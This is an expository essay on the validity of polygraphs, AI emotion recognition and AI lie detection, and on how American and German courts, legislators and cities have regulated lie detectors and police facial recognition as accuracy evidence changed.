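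Whether 56% is good enough depends on what happens to the people who fail. It may justify investigating a suspect further, but an employer who dismissed everyone who failed would be wrong 44% of the time. Doctors accept imperfect screening tests partly because they can follow up with a better test, but the council pointed out that no better test exists for lying. It advised that if agencies screen employees at all, they should treat a failed test only as a reason to investigate. Even that means investigating about 200 people for every spy. An agency might think this worthwhile, since one spy can do enormous damage, but it would also have to consider the good people who resign or never apply.

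### Measuring the right thing

A test has construct validity if it measures what it is said to measure. A thermometer would pick out malaria patients in a clinic better than chance, because malaria causes fever, but it would also flag people with flu. It measures temperature, so it has no construct validity as a test for malaria. The polygraph has a similar problem, because it can flag truthful people who are afraid, and the National Research Council found no serious attempt to establish its construct validity.

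A thermometer may find most malaria patients, which could be enough for a doctor with no other equipment, but its accuracy depends on the circumstances. It does well where nearly every fever is malaria and badly during a flu outbreak, and a doctor who did not know what it measured could not predict the difference. Similarly, if the polygraph responds to fear, it should do well when liars are frightened and honest people are calm, but worse when a liar is calm or an honest person is frightened. The council cited evidence that honest people may react like liars if others already believe them guilty or if they belong to a stigmatised group, which an experiment on psychology students could easily miss.

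People who argue about emotion recognition often mean different things by "works". Castro says that it frequently works, by which he means that its answers are often right. Marda and Jakubowska are talking about whether it detects feelings at all when they say that it can never work as claimed. Both claims could be correct, just as a thermometer can often indicate malaria correctly without detecting it.

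### Useful without being accurate

The council accepted that the polygraph may be useful for obtaining confessions and for deterring employees from breaking security rules, if people believe it works. Researchers sometimes use a "bogus pipeline", an inert machine that the person being questioned believes is a real polygraph. The council knew of no evidence that people confess more readily when the polygraph is real.

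Someone who cares only about getting confessions could say that the polygraph works despite its error rate. This does not answer the complaint that honest people fail the test, because a confession may show that one suspect was guilty but does not help an innocent person who failed.

The council also expected evidence against the polygraph's validity to make it less useful in the long run, which complicates claim testing. A seller might be able to prove that suspects confess during the test, but fewer would confess if the seller also had to explain that they do so because they overestimate the machine. Officials can overestimate it too, and the council worried that they would relax other precautions once an employee had passed, even though most spies pass under the lenient standard.

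### Emotion recognition and the missing answer key

In a mock-crime experiment, researchers know who is lying because they assigned the roles. Correct answers known independently of the test are called ground truth. Emotion recognition lacks ground truth, so developers rely on onlookers' judgements, people's own reports or, as Prégent notes, indirect signs such as how long someone keeps watching a film.

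Many early systems learned from photographs of people pretending to feel an emotion. The 2019 review that Marda and Jakubowska cite, by the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and her colleagues, looked for evidence that each emotion has its own facial expression. Prégent reports that it found expressions to be "considerably more variable and dependent on context" than that theory allows. Barrett's best-known example is a close-up of Serena Williams just after she won the 2008 US Open, in which she seems to be screaming in terror. Even when professional actors portrayed 13 kinds of emotion for *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states*, only fear, happiness and surprise produced moderately consistent and distinctive faces.

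Those findings concern visible expressions, and newer systems use more than that. Simhon, Meiran and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Valence and Arousal*, filmed 110 students with ordinary, near-infrared and thermal cameras, which pick up changes in blood flow and temperature invisible to an onlooker. The students watched short videos meant to evoke disgust, fear, amusement, sexual desire or no emotion. From the face alone, the software identified the type of video about 44% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The researchers also argue that the face shows more than how pleasant and intense a feeling is.

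This is good evidence that faces carry information about emotion, but the software was wrong more often than right, even though the students sat with their heads on a chin rest. The software was scored against the intended emotion, which the students reported feeling only 71% of the time, so software that correctly identified every reported emotion would have scored about 71%.

Most developers train their software on onlookers' judgements, because these are cheap to collect for thousands of recordings. El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost (2026), in *What You Feel Is Not What They See*, tested how well such software predicts what speakers say they feel. They trained models on podcast recordings that onlookers had rated for how excited and how positive the speaker sounded, then tested them on short monologues by people who rated their own feelings straight afterwards. On a scale where 1 is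 perfect agreement and 0 is none, the speech model's agreement on excitement was 0.48 with onlookers but close to zero with the speakers. On positive and negative feeling, a text model's agreement fell from 0.64 with onlookers to about 0.3 with speakers, and a large language model with no special training did about as well.

Software can therefore match onlookers' ratings well and still measure almost nothing about how excited a person feels. Other researchers have found the same gap between people's own reports and outsiders' judgments. In *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz* (2025), customers' reports of their own emotions agreed only weakly with the labels outsiders gave their messages, at about 0.21 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (2025) found that both people and language models diverged most from writers' own labels on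 ambiguous emotions such as confusion and surprise.

El-Tawil and her colleagues also found that agreement on positive and negative feeling rose to between 0.6 and 0.8 when speakers talked about something that mattered to them personally. The highest score came from a language model that had also classified which passages were personal, so the result needs checking with human judges. It is plausible, though, because people who talk about a divorce or a new baby often express their feelings clearly in words, and a listener could probably recognize them too.

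Self-reports are also an imperfect standard for judging accuracy. In another set of recordings that El-Tawil and her colleagues used, actors rated their own emotions after watching themselves on video, and the software's results matched their ratings much more closely. The researchers think the delay partly explains this. An actor who watches the recording sees what an onlooker sees, and may rate the performance instead of the feeling.

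The software also works better for some emotions than for others. In *Divergence between facial expressions and self-reported emotions*, automatic scores of people's faces tracked the joy they reported but not the sadness. *Facial obstructions and baseline correction shape affective computing’s detection of emotion–behavior relationships* tested FaceReader, a commercial program. FaceReader's scores tracked how pleasant people said they felt, but not how aroused they felt. In one group, the scores also tracked sadness and anger.

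Average emotional reactions are easier to predict than individual ones. *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* collected reactions from people in North America, Europe and Japan to 2,185 videos. Researchers could use viewers' expressions to very accurately predict the average feeling a video evoked, but individuals varied a great deal. Software that predicts feelings from expressions might work for a film studio that wants to know whether audiences enjoy a trailer, but fail for an employer who wants to know whether one applicant is nervous.

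Onlookers' labels are a good test of the more modest claim that software can detect how a person looks to others. A politician rehearsing a speech may want to know whether he looks angry, and he could find out from software trained on onlookers' opinions. The same software would mislead a manager who wanted to know whether an employee was actually angry.

### Lie detection with AI

AI lie detectors analyse what people say, how they sound or how they look. *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* (Loconte, Festor and colleagues, 2026) combined the results of 3,653 models that analyse text. On average, the models were right 74.4% of the time when half the statements were lies. Large language models did slightly worse than simple statistical methods, but researchers had mostly asked them for an answer without training them for the task. The review's searches ended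 in March 2025, so it does not cover the newest models.

Even this figure may overstate how well the software works. Only 12% of the reports used statements that researchers could check against the facts. A quarter used a set of hotel reviews, with genuine ones from TripAdvisor and fake ones from paid online workers. A model could do well on this set by learning how the two groups write, without learning anything about lying. Models tested on a different dataset lost up to 4.7 percentage points. Most experiments also used entirely made-up stories, whereas real liars often change one detail of a true story. In *When lies are mostly truthful* (2025), the best model classified 64% of such statements correctly.

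Video systems do worse when the setting changes. *DecepGPT* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that was right between 61% and 73% of the time on three datasets when it had been trained on similar clips. On a dataset it had not been trained on, its average fell to 60%. *DeceptionX* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar fall, to 57%. It also gives results for Google's Gemini 3 Pro, a general model released in November 2025, used without special training. Gemini scored 62% on clips from a game show, and 53% and 52% on two sets of laboratory recordings.

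Huang and colleagues also collected clips from versions of the television game *To Tell the Truth* in four countries. In each round, three contestants claim the same profession, and two of them are lying. Their system averaged 62.6% accuracy when they trained and tested it on clips from the same country. Always answering "lying" would have been right about 67% of the time.

The best recent result on unfamiliar material comes from a competition that Zhu, Niu and colleagues (2026) describe in *SVC 2026*. The winning team turned measurements of facial movement into written descriptions, had a large language model interpret them, and scored 71%. The teams in second and third place scored about 57%, and another of their scores suggests that they did so largely by giving nearly every clip the same answer. The winning result shows that progress is possible, but other researchers still need to repeat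 it elsewhere. One of the training datasets also had doubtful labels, because it consisted of courtroom clips labelled according to the outcome of the trial, and the software would have learned any mistakes the juries made.

Defenders of these systems can fairly compare them with human judgment. People detect lies only about 54% of the time, according to *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2025), and Loconte and colleagues argue that software is the best method available. If an interviewer is going to judge an applicant's honesty anyway, a program that is right 74% of the time may reduce the number of mistakes. But it may also lead an employer to judge thousands of people whom nobody would otherwise have suspected. If 20% of 10,000 applicants lie, and the program is equally accurate with liars and honest people, it would flag 1,480 liars and 2,080 honest applicants.

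### What would show that the task is possible

It is hard to prove that no system could ever infer lies or emotions, but a well-designed experiment could disprove this for a particular task. Loconte and colleagues suggest how such an experiment might begin. Researchers would publish their plan, freeze the model against further changes, and only then collect new statements to test it on. They would need statements whose truth they could check, such as descriptions of an object they had handed to the speaker.

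The new statements should come from different people in a different setting, and some speakers should have practised deceiving the system. The researchers would also have to rule out shortcuts like the one in the hotel reviews, for example by having the same people write both the true and the false statements. If the model still did clearly better than chance, including with honest people who were frightened, it would be hard to argue that it detected only fear.

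For emotions, the experiment would need to compare the software's output with several measures of what people feel, because no single measure is reliable. Researchers could ask people many times over several weeks what they are feeling at that moment, and see whether the software predicts their answers better than a close friend does. They could also check whether it predicts what people do next, such as leaving a conversation. Software that passed all these checks might still be detecting something other than emotion, but critics would then have to say what it was.

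Showing that a system is fit for screening takes far more evidence than showing that the task is possible. A few hundred people could be enough to establish that a lie detector does better than chance. A developer would have to test about 3,750 honest people without a false alarm to be 95% confident that the detector's false positive rate is below 0.08%, the level needed in the example of the ten spies. The typical laboratory study in the council's review had 48 participants.

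## Lie detectors in American and German law

Courts had to decide whether to admit polygraph results long before anyone had evidence of that quality. American courts have mostly excluded them because they doubted that the test works. Germany's highest court for criminal cases, the Federal Court of Justice (Bundesgerichtshof, or BGH), first excluded them to protect human dignity. In 1998 it ruled that voluntary tests do not violate human dignity, but it still excluded the results.

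### An insight into the soul

In the first German case, decided in 1954, the BGH refused to allow a polygraph test that prosecutors had asked for and the accused had agreed to. *Die Anerkennung des Lügendetektors in europäischen Rechtsordnungen* (Matz 1999), a comparison of European laws on lie detectors, quotes the court as holding that the answer did not depend on whether the polygraph helped to solve crimes. The judges mentioned doubts about its accuracy, but they relied on the constitution's protection of human dignity and on a suspect's freedom to decide what to say. They reasoned that someone attached to a polygraph chooses his spoken answers but cannot stop his unconscious from "answering" as well. In their view, measuring hidden processes in a defendant's body was different from noticing that he blushed or trembled in court, which judges were allowed to do.

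The Federal Constitutional Court took the same view in 1981, in the case of a man who wanted a polygraph test to clear himself of murder and was sentenced to life in prison. It held that the test would turn him into "a mere appendage of an apparatus". It also held that his consent was not free, because someone facing a long sentence is under too much pressure to turn down a chance to prove his innocence. According to *The Legal Status of the Polygraph in Germany* (Floren, 2025), the court also worried about error, since even a test with a 90% success rate could clear a guilty man.

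Putzke, a law professor who wants courts to admit the tests, calls this reasoning cynical in the commentary *Untersuchung mittels eines Polygraphen (Lügendetektor) als ungeeignetes Beweismittel*. Putzke argues that an innocent man might spend his life in prison because judges wanted to protect his personality from a test he had asked for.

### How invalidity removed the dignity objection

In 1997 a court in Mannheim convicted a man of sexually abusing a child. He had asked for a polygraph test to support his denial, and the court had refused because a defendant must not become a mere object of the proceedings. On his appeal, the BGH heard four experts and ruled that a voluntary test does not violate human dignity (BGH, 1998).

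In 1954 the judges feared that the polygraph would give an "insight into the soul" of the accused. In 1998 experts persuaded the court that no bodily reaction is specific to lying, and that the charts support only vague conclusions about a person's emotions. Because a machine that cannot tell whether someone is lying gives no insight into his soul, the court concluded that the polygraph does not violate his dignity in the way the earlier judges had feared.

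The judges who made the 1954 rule declared the science irrelevant, but their objection assumed that the polygraph revealed something real about a person's mind. The rule therefore depended on accuracy more than they admitted. When later judges stopped believing that the polygraph worked this way, the objection lost much of its force, as the danger rationale predicts.

The court also relied on consent. It reasoned that dignity includes the freedom to decide one's own fate, so the state cannot use dignity to deny an accused man a defence he wants. It rejected the argument that voluntary tests would put pressure on other defendants to take them, because judges may not hold a defendant's refusal or silence against him.

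Matz considers consent the decisive reason, although the judges themselves attached "decisive importance" to the missing link between mental states and bodily reactions. The limits of the ruling support Matz, because the court approved only voluntary tests, even though a polygraph gives no more insight into the soul of someone forced to take it than of someone who volunteers. If the machine's failure had been enough by itself, the court could also have dropped the objection about insight into the soul for compelled tests.

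Despite the change, the BGH upheld the defendant's conviction. It used the same expert evidence to declare the polygraph "wholly unsuitable" as evidence. The Mannheim court had given the wrong reason for refusing the test, but the refusal stood because the test would have proved nothing.

Supporters of the polygraph had cited success rates of about 70% to 90%. The BGH gave these figures no weight, partly because of how researchers had selected their cases. In one Canadian study, police had tested suspects in 402 cases, but the researchers could use only the 89 in which they thought they knew the truth. In 52 of these, the suspect had failed the test and the proof of guilt was a confession. Physical evidence supported only one of those confessions, and failing the test may have led some suspects to confess. The judges also noted that a man falsely accused of abuse may fear for his job and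 his children, and so react as strongly as a guilty man.

The court also found the "guilty knowledge" test unsuitable. This test checks for reactions to details that only the culprit should recognise, such as where a stolen watch had been lying. The court found it unsuitable because, by the time of a trial, an innocent defendant has learned these details from the case against him. Matz sees no constitutional obstacle to the police using the test earlier, with the suspect's agreement.

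Under the ruling, results from the more common test, which uses control questions, could count as evidence in the future if enough data showed that particular bodily reactions were closely connected with true or false statements, "for whatever reason". Such data would have made no difference under the 1954 rule.

### Attempts to reopen the question

In 2010 another defendant asked for a voluntary test, this time at public expense. The BGH replied that the data were still insufficient and that a new simulation with 65 participants did not change this. It added that its 1998 objections would stand even if the results had slight value as evidence.

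Putzke complains that the judges heard no experts this time and dealt with the science in six sentences. Specialists who met in Düsseldorf that month had agreed that the test does better than chance. They disagreed about how reliably it clears innocent people, and Putzke mentions figures of 60%, 77% and 95%. At 60%, the test would fail to clear four in ten innocent suspects, which supports the court's caution. But "wholly unsuitable" is a harsh verdict on a test that does better than chance, especially when courts accept other psychological evidence whose accuracy is also disputed.

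Putzke also accuses one of the experts from 1998 of failing to mention that the poor results in the Canadian study came from examiners who saw only the charts, while the examiners who had met the suspects did well. Putzke treats this as evidence for the polygraph. It could equally mean that the examiners who had met the suspects relied on what they knew about them, and that the charts contributed little.

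Better studies could answer most of the BGH's objections, but not its 1998 argument that a success rate describes a group and gives no information about whether a particular result is correct. Taken literally, that argument would exclude a lie detector that was right 99% of the time, along with much other scientific evidence.

Some lower courts have departed from the higher courts' position. Several family courts accepted polygraph results in the 1990s. A court in Oldenburg relied on a test that gave a 95% probability that a father was innocent of the suspicion against him. Polygraphs are of particular interest to family judges because a parent accused of abuse may have to disprove the accusation to see his child.

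Floren reports that the local court in Bautzen admitted polygraph tests of both the complainant and the accused in a rape trial in 2013. The court pointed out that Polish courts had long accepted them. In a child abuse case in 2016, the same court required that the test be voluntary, ordered by a judge or prosecutor, and carried out by a certified expert under laboratory conditions. The result could be used only in the accused's favor. The local court in Schwäbisch Hall admitted tests in family cases in 2021 and 2022.

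Bautzen's one-sided rule makes sense if the test is informative but imperfect, since evidence too weak to remove a reasonable doubt about guilt may still be strong enough to raise one. But the rule may make the test less accurate. The polygraph relies on the theory that liars fear discovery, and a guilty suspect has less to fear if he knows that failing cannot hurt him. Another panel of the BGH had raised this problem in October 1998, when a defendant produced a favourable test he had arranged privately.

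Floren considers these rulings isolated and does not expect German criminal courts to use the polygraph widely any time soon. He thinks the remaining obstacle is more scientific than legal, and calls for research to overcome it. Such research could matter in court only because the BGH had replaced a rule about dignity with one about evidence.

### The American courtroom

From the start, American courts based their rule on evidence about whether lie detectors work. In *Frye v. United States* (1923), a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., refused to admit an early lie detector test. According to Matz, the judges found that scientists did not accept the results and that the method was not accurate enough. Courts followed this decision for about 70 years.

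In *United States v. Scheffer*, decided in March 1998, the US Supreme Court considered a military rule that excluded polygraph results even when the accused wanted to use them. The BGH reported later that year that the Supreme Court had upheld the rule because the president had not acted arbitrarily in banning the results when experts disagreed about the polygraph's reliability. The Supreme Court also stressed that nobody can know whether an examiner has reached the right conclusion in a particular case.

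Four of the nine justices also thought that a lie detector would interfere with the jury's job of deciding who is telling the truth, an objection that did not depend on the test making errors. The other justices who upheld the rule did not join that part of the opinion, so the ruling rests on reliability.

The German judges were similarly concerned that they would have to accept an examiner's conclusion without being able to check it, and so could not take full responsibility for the verdict. Putzke answers that a judge does not need to understand a method in detail once scientists have shown that it is reliable. This is a good reply for most expert evidence, such as a DNA test, which may show that the accused touched a knife but leaves the court to decide what that means. But an accurate lie detector could show whether the accused lied when he denied the killing, which would leave the jury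 with little to decide. The argument about the jury's role would therefore grow stronger as lie detectors became more accurate.

### Private employers and the 1988 Act

When President Reagan wanted to use the polygraph more widely, a House committee asked Congress's Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) to review the scientific evidence. In March 1983 Reagan authorised federal agencies to make employees take tests during investigations of leaks, and his administration later approved wider screening of people with access to secrets. The OTA found some support for tests in criminal investigations but almost no research on screening. It also warned that punishing people who refused could make the results less valid, since the test requires cooperation.

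The Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 largely followed this division. The House of Representatives had passed a bill that banned testing by private employers but exempted two industries. The Senate Committee on Labor and Human Resources preferred to distinguish between kinds of test, and quoted the OTA's finding on screening. The committee estimated that 70% of employers' tests were for job applicants and another 15% were random checks of staff, so its bill would end about 85% of testing. Associations of bankers, grocers and restaurants that had opposed the House bill supported this one.

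The committee also had practical reasons for a federal law. Employers were evading state bans. For example, one company told a job applicant in Maryland that he would be assigned to a store in Virginia, where he would have to take the test. The committee found no evidence that businesses lost more to theft in states that banned the polygraph.

Senator Strom Thurmond, who voted against the bill, thought the Constitution left the matter to the states, 44 of which already had laws on polygraphs at work. Senator Dan Quayle made an objection that applies to the invalidity rationale in general. If Congress bans the polygraph because it makes mistakes, he asked, what about personality tests, written honesty tests, or an interviewer's reaction to an applicant? The committee had left written psychological tests out of the bill because it had heard few complaints about them, not because anyone had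 shown that they worked. It could still defend this choice, because a legislature may reasonably start with the test that hurts the most people.

The final Act fits the evidence less well than the committee's bill. It lets security firms and companies that make or distribute controlled drugs test certain job applicants, although the committee had found no good evidence for such tests. Quayle had asked why the polygraph should be unreliable for exactly these kinds of business. Congress seems to have decided that some employers needed the test more, but an employer's need does not affect the test's accuracy.

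Lawyers have also used the reason for the Act to interpret it. Cullen (1990), in *The Specific Incident Exemption of the Employee Polygraph Protection Act*, argued that courts should read the exemption for investigating thefts and other losses generously, because Congress had found some evidence that such tests were valid. But Cullen also described complaints unrelated to accuracy. The brewer Coors, for example, had asked employees "Are you a Communist?" during polygraph tests, a question that would have been more intrusive if the machine were accurate.

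### Screening at the Energy Department

The Act does not cover government employers, which had to decide for themselves how far to trust the polygraph. The Department of Energy, which runs America's nuclear weapons laboratories, began screening in 1999 after intelligence suggested that China had stolen weapons secrets. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*, the department first tested about 800 people. That autumn Congress told the department to cover 13,000. The energy secretary, Bill Richardson, replied that 800 would be enough, but Congress expanded the programme again the following year.

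Scientists at the laboratories objected that the tests were not valid. In 2001 Congress told the department to redesign the programme in light of a scientific review, which the National Research Council published in 2003. The council advised against relying on the polygraph for screening, and in October 2006 the department began requiring a specific cause to screen anyone. This cut the number of employees subject to testing from an estimated 20,000 or more to between 2,000 and 2,500.

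This is the clearest American example of new evidence changing a polygraph rule, but the change took more than three years, and members of Congress had criticised the department's first response to the review. The 2006 rule also counts selection for a random security check as a specific cause, so some screening continued. A department that wants to deter wrongdoing and prompt admissions has a reason to keep some random tests even if it doubts the results.

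### Job interviews analysed by AI

Employers who want honest staff can now use software that analyses video interviews. The law firm Venable (2024) warned that employers who use AI this way might be liable under the 1988 Act, because its definition of a lie detector includes any "similar device". Sellers could respond that their software assesses personality, not honesty, or that software is not a "device" under the Act.

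Brendan Baker sued under a Massachusetts law, rather than the federal Act, claiming that an AI interview was a lie detector test. He had applied for a job at the pharmacy chain CVS in 2021 and taken a video interview run by HireVue. Legal Dive reports that the interview used technology from another company, Affectiva, to track his face. Massachusetts bans lie detector tests in hiring, and JD Supra's *Compliance Check* explains that the ban covers any device or written exam used to detect deception or assess honesty. Employers must print a notice of the ban on their application forms, and Baker said he never received one.

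Baker alleged that HireVue had claimed its product could help with "lie detection" and "screen out embellishers", according to New England Biz Law Update (2024). A federal judge, Patti Saris, allowed his claim about the missing notice to go ahead. Bloomberg Law's *New Lie-Detecting AI for Job Interviews Risks Violating Old Laws* (2024) described wider implications for software marketed as able to evaluate candidates' integrity. But the judge had decided only that Baker's allegations were sufficient to continue, and CVS later reached a tentative settlement, so the case did not resolve how the 1988 Act applies to AI.

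Baker did not have to argue that the software made mistakes. New York's law similarly covers an instrument that "purports to determine the truth or falsity" of what an employee says. Under laws like these, advertising that software can detect lies could help to show that it is illegal, and proving the claim would be no defence. Claim testing would allow a company to advertise the software this way if it proved the claim. Sellers therefore have a reason to describe their software more vaguely, even if employers still use it to judge honesty.

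### Which rules would survive an accurate lie detector?

Suppose that a company built a lie detector that was almost never wrong, and that independent scientists confirmed it.

| Rule | Likely effect of an accurate lie detector |
|---|---|
| *Frye* and the reliability argument in *Scheffer* | The reason for excluding the results would disappear |
| The German ruling of 1954 | It would have excluded the results anyway |
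| The German ruling of 1998 | The results could become evidence, but the dignity objection might return |
| The 1988 Act | The ban would continue until Congress changed it |
| The Energy Department's rule of 2006 | The department could justify wide screening again |

If lie detectors became accurate, the 1988 Act would survive at first because its wording does not mention accuracy, but employers would have a much better case for repeal. Estimates of annual employee theft in the 1980s ranged from $9.2 billion to $50 billion, and an accurate test would catch thieves without ruining honest workers. Defenders of the Act would have to rely on privacy arguments.

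Bans on compelled lie detector tests in criminal cases would be less vulnerable to improvements in the machines. Matz bases Germany's ban on the principle that nobody has to help convict himself, and India's Supreme Court similarly protected the choice to stay silent. This argument applies even when the test result is correct, because the complaint is about being forced to incriminate oneself.

Voluntary tests in Germany are the hardest case. To meet the BGH's 1998 standard, a device would have to show whether the accused was lying. But the court had dismissed the dignity objection partly because the polygraph could not do this. Matz therefore expects that a device offering real insight would force judges to consider dignity again. Putzke imagines them deciding that a test respects dignity only until it works, and says that one could only shake one's head at this. The position is consistent,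 since a machine that reads the mind is more intrusive than one that fails to. But it would be hard on innocent defendants, who could not use any test to support their case, because courts would reject unreliable tests as worthless evidence and reliable ones as too intrusive.

If consent was the decisive reason in 1998, an innocent man could choose to take the accurate test and the court could acquit him. But the Constitutional Court's concern from 1981 would become more serious, because a defendant who refused such a reliable test would look guilty. The law could still forbid judges to count the refusal against him, but they would find it very hard to ignore.

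## Facial recognition: limits argued from errors, and what happened as errors fell

Nobody has built an accurate lie detector, so we can only guess how the law would treat one. Facial recognition did become much more accurate, while American cities and states were deciding whether their police could use it. Critics wanted limits partly because the software made mistakes, especially about women and Black people. If mistakes had been the only reason, the limits should have loosened as the software improved. Many did, but crime and lobbying were also rising, so better accuracy may not have been the cause.

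### Guessing a person's sex and matching a face

In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested commercial software that guesses from a photograph whether someone is male or female. They collected official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries, and had a dermatologist classify the members' skin types. Then they ran the portraits through products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++. The table gives the error rates they reported.

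| Product | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% | 6.3% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% | 10.0% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% | 12.1% |

Microsoft could have advertised its product as almost 94% accurate, even though it was wrong about roughly one in five darker-skinned women. Bad photographs do not seem to explain the gap, because the South African portraits were the most consistent in pose and lighting, and all of Microsoft's errors on them were for darker-skinned women.

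Facial recognition, unlike the software discussed above, is used to identify people. It turns each photograph into a list of numbers, compares two lists, and gives a score for how similar the faces are. If the score reaches a threshold, the system treats the photographs as showing the same person.

Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, tested that job for NIST, the government laboratory. They ran 189 algorithms on 18 million photographs of more than eight million people. False matches were often 10 to 100 times as common in one group as in another, and sometimes the gap was larger. In good-quality photographs from immigration applications, false match rates were highest for people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and lowest for Eastern Europeans. Several algorithms developed in China had low rates for East Asian faces, which suggests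 that the choice of training photographs matters. In American police mugshots, the rates were highest for American Indians and also raised for Black and Asian people. The rate of failing to match two photographs of the same person varied much less between groups, usually by a factor of less than three.

Grother and colleagues complained that many people cited studies of sex classification as evidence against facial recognition, which those studies had not tested. Anyone who cited *Gender Shades* to tell a city council that police searches misidentified about a third of Black women was misusing it. But this correction did not clear facial recognition of bias, because NIST had now found large racial gaps in the error rates of face matching itself. It had also found a few highly accurate search algorithms with no detectable gap in false positives, so such gaps were not inevitable.

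### The first limits

In May 2019 San Francisco became the first large American city to ban its police and other departments from using facial recognition. The ordinance stated that the technology would worsen racial injustice and threaten people's ability to live free of continuous government monitoring. More accurate software could ease the concern about racial injustice, but it would make the concern about monitoring more serious.

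Three large companies restricted their facial recognition technology in June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd. IBM stopped selling general-purpose facial recognition and condemned its use for mass surveillance and racial profiling. Amazon barred police from using its software for a year, to give Congress time to write rules, and later extended the ban indefinitely. Microsoft said it would not sell the technology to American police departments until there was a national law governing it. Neither Amazon nor Microsoft promised to supply police again once error rates fell to a certain level.

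About two dozen state and local governments restricted facial recognition between 2019 and 2021, according to *U.S. cities are backing off banning facial recognition as crime rises* (Dave, 2022). Dave, a Reuters reporter, attributes the restrictions to studies of racial differences in the technology's errors and to the momentum of the Black Lives Matter protests.

Secrecy mattered too. According to The Lens' *New Orleans City Council bans facial recognition, predictive policing*, the city passed its ban in 2020, a month after journalists revealed that the police had been using facial recognition despite years of denials. The ACLU of Louisiana, a civil liberties group, welcomed the end of surveillance it called "ineffective" and "biased". In Virginia, Delegate Lashrecse Aird drafted a ban after a newspaper found that detectives in Norfolk had used an app from Clearview AI without telling city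 leaders. The app searches a huge collection of photographs gathered largely from social media. According to PW Perspective's *Virginia lawmakers ban police use of facial recognition*, no legislator voted against the bill. It stopped local and campus police from using the technology unless the legislature authorised it, which dealt with the secrecy but set no standard of accuracy.

### How much better the software became

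Much of the improvement came before the bans. NIST had reported "massive gains in accuracy" between 2013 and 2018, with at least 30 developers overtaking the best algorithm of late 2013. Progress has continued since. ID Tech's *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024) reports that an algorithm from the Japanese company NEC missed 0.15% of the people who were in a database, at a setting where 0.1% of searches for people not in it produced a false match.

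Lower-ranked products are now accurate too. In March 2026, Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* reported on an algorithm that ranked 112th among more than 350 in a test on border photographs. It failed to match two pictures of the same person about 1% of the time, at a threshold that allowed one false match in a million comparisons.

Gaps between groups remain. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard*, updated in December 2025, includes an example in which false matches were about 200 times as common for East Asian women, and 19 times as common for West African women, as for European women. In another example, the false match rate was no more than three times the rate for Eastern European women.

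Part of the first gap arises because the test database held more than three times as many East Asian women as Eastern European women, which gave more chances of a false match, but this cannot account for a factor of 200. The database also held fewer West African women than Eastern European women, so the factor of 19 may understate how prone the software is to falsely matching their faces. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* explains that false positives come mainly from real similarity between faces and occur even in pristine photographs, so better cameras would not solve the problem. A police force could largely avoid it by buying one of the better algorithms, but might not if it relied on the industry's average progress.

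### Virginia replaces its ban with a test

In March 2022, eight months after Virginia's ban took effect, legislators voted to replace it. The new law allows police to use facial recognition to help identify suspects, victims, witnesses and bodies. The Code of Virginia requires the algorithm to have achieved a true positive rate of at least 98% in a relevant NIST test, with minimal variation between demographic groups.

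This is claim testing, but the 98% figure measures only how often the software finds a person who is in the database, and missing that person is the less worrying kind of mistake. An algorithm could pass while also matching many innocent people, since a lower threshold produces more correct matches and more false ones. The requirement of minimal variation would not prevent this if the false matches were spread evenly.

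Insurance Journal's *Virginia Lawmakers Approve Relaxing Ban on Facial Recognition Technology* (2022) quotes the bill's sponsor, Senator Scott Surovell, as expecting the change to help police solve and prosecute crime "more efficiently". Several legislators said they had always seen the ban as temporary, to give them time to evaluate the technology. Surovell told Reuters that developers had little say in the 2021 law but came prepared the next year, and Biometric Update's *Virginia facial recognition ban a signature away from being banned* reported that Clearview had hired six lobbyists.

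The case for repeal had rested on what police could do with the software, but few departments used it afterwards. The Virginia Department of Criminal Justice Services' *Use of Facial Recognition Technology by Virginia Law Enforcement Agencies* (2025) found no public reports of use in 2023 or 2024. Only three of the 154 police departments in its survey analysis said they had used the technology. Two of them had not reported it because they wanted to protect investigations, and the third did not know that it had to report. Of the departments that had never considered the technology, 67 said they lacked the money and 57 said they had never thought of it. Only a few cited the state's rules.

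### New Orleans moves towards live recognition

The argument for repeal in New Orleans was mainly about crime. Homicide reports over two years were 67% higher than in the previous two years, and the police superintendent said technology was "needed to solve these crimes". In July 2022 the council voted 4–2 to let police request facial recognition when investigating violent crimes, according to Police Magazine's *New Orleans Council Approves Police Use of Facial Recognition* (2022). Mayor LaToya Cantrell praised a "force multiplying tool" in the City of New Orleans' *Mayor Cantrell Praises Passage of Facial Recognition Technology Ordinance* (2022).

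The council added safeguards a few weeks later but dropped a plan to require a judge's approval for each police request. The judges had objected, saying they needed to understand the technology better first, according to The Lens' *Council passes 'guardrails' ordinance on police use of facial recognition* (2022).

Meanwhile, a private non-profit, Project NOLA, was running a more ambitious system. *Project Dystopia* (Agaro, 2025) describes a network with more than 200 facial recognition cameras that compared passers-by with lists of wanted people and alerted the police in real time. Officers had been receiving the alerts since 2022. The ACLU of Louisiana told Michigan Public (2025) that the city's ordinance allowed some facial recognition but not live recognition by a third party.

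Superintendent Anne Kirkpatrick paused the alerts in April 2025 amid questions about their legality, then asked the council to loosen the rules. The proposed ordinance would have let the police or an outside operator scan public places for people on a watchlist. It would also have banned using the data for immigration enforcement, according to Biometric Update's *New Orleans to vote on nation's first real-time facial recognition policing program*. Council member Oliver Thomas, who had backed the ordinance, withdrew it in August. Axios' *New Orleans delays decision on facial recognition expansion* (2025) reported a further delay in September.

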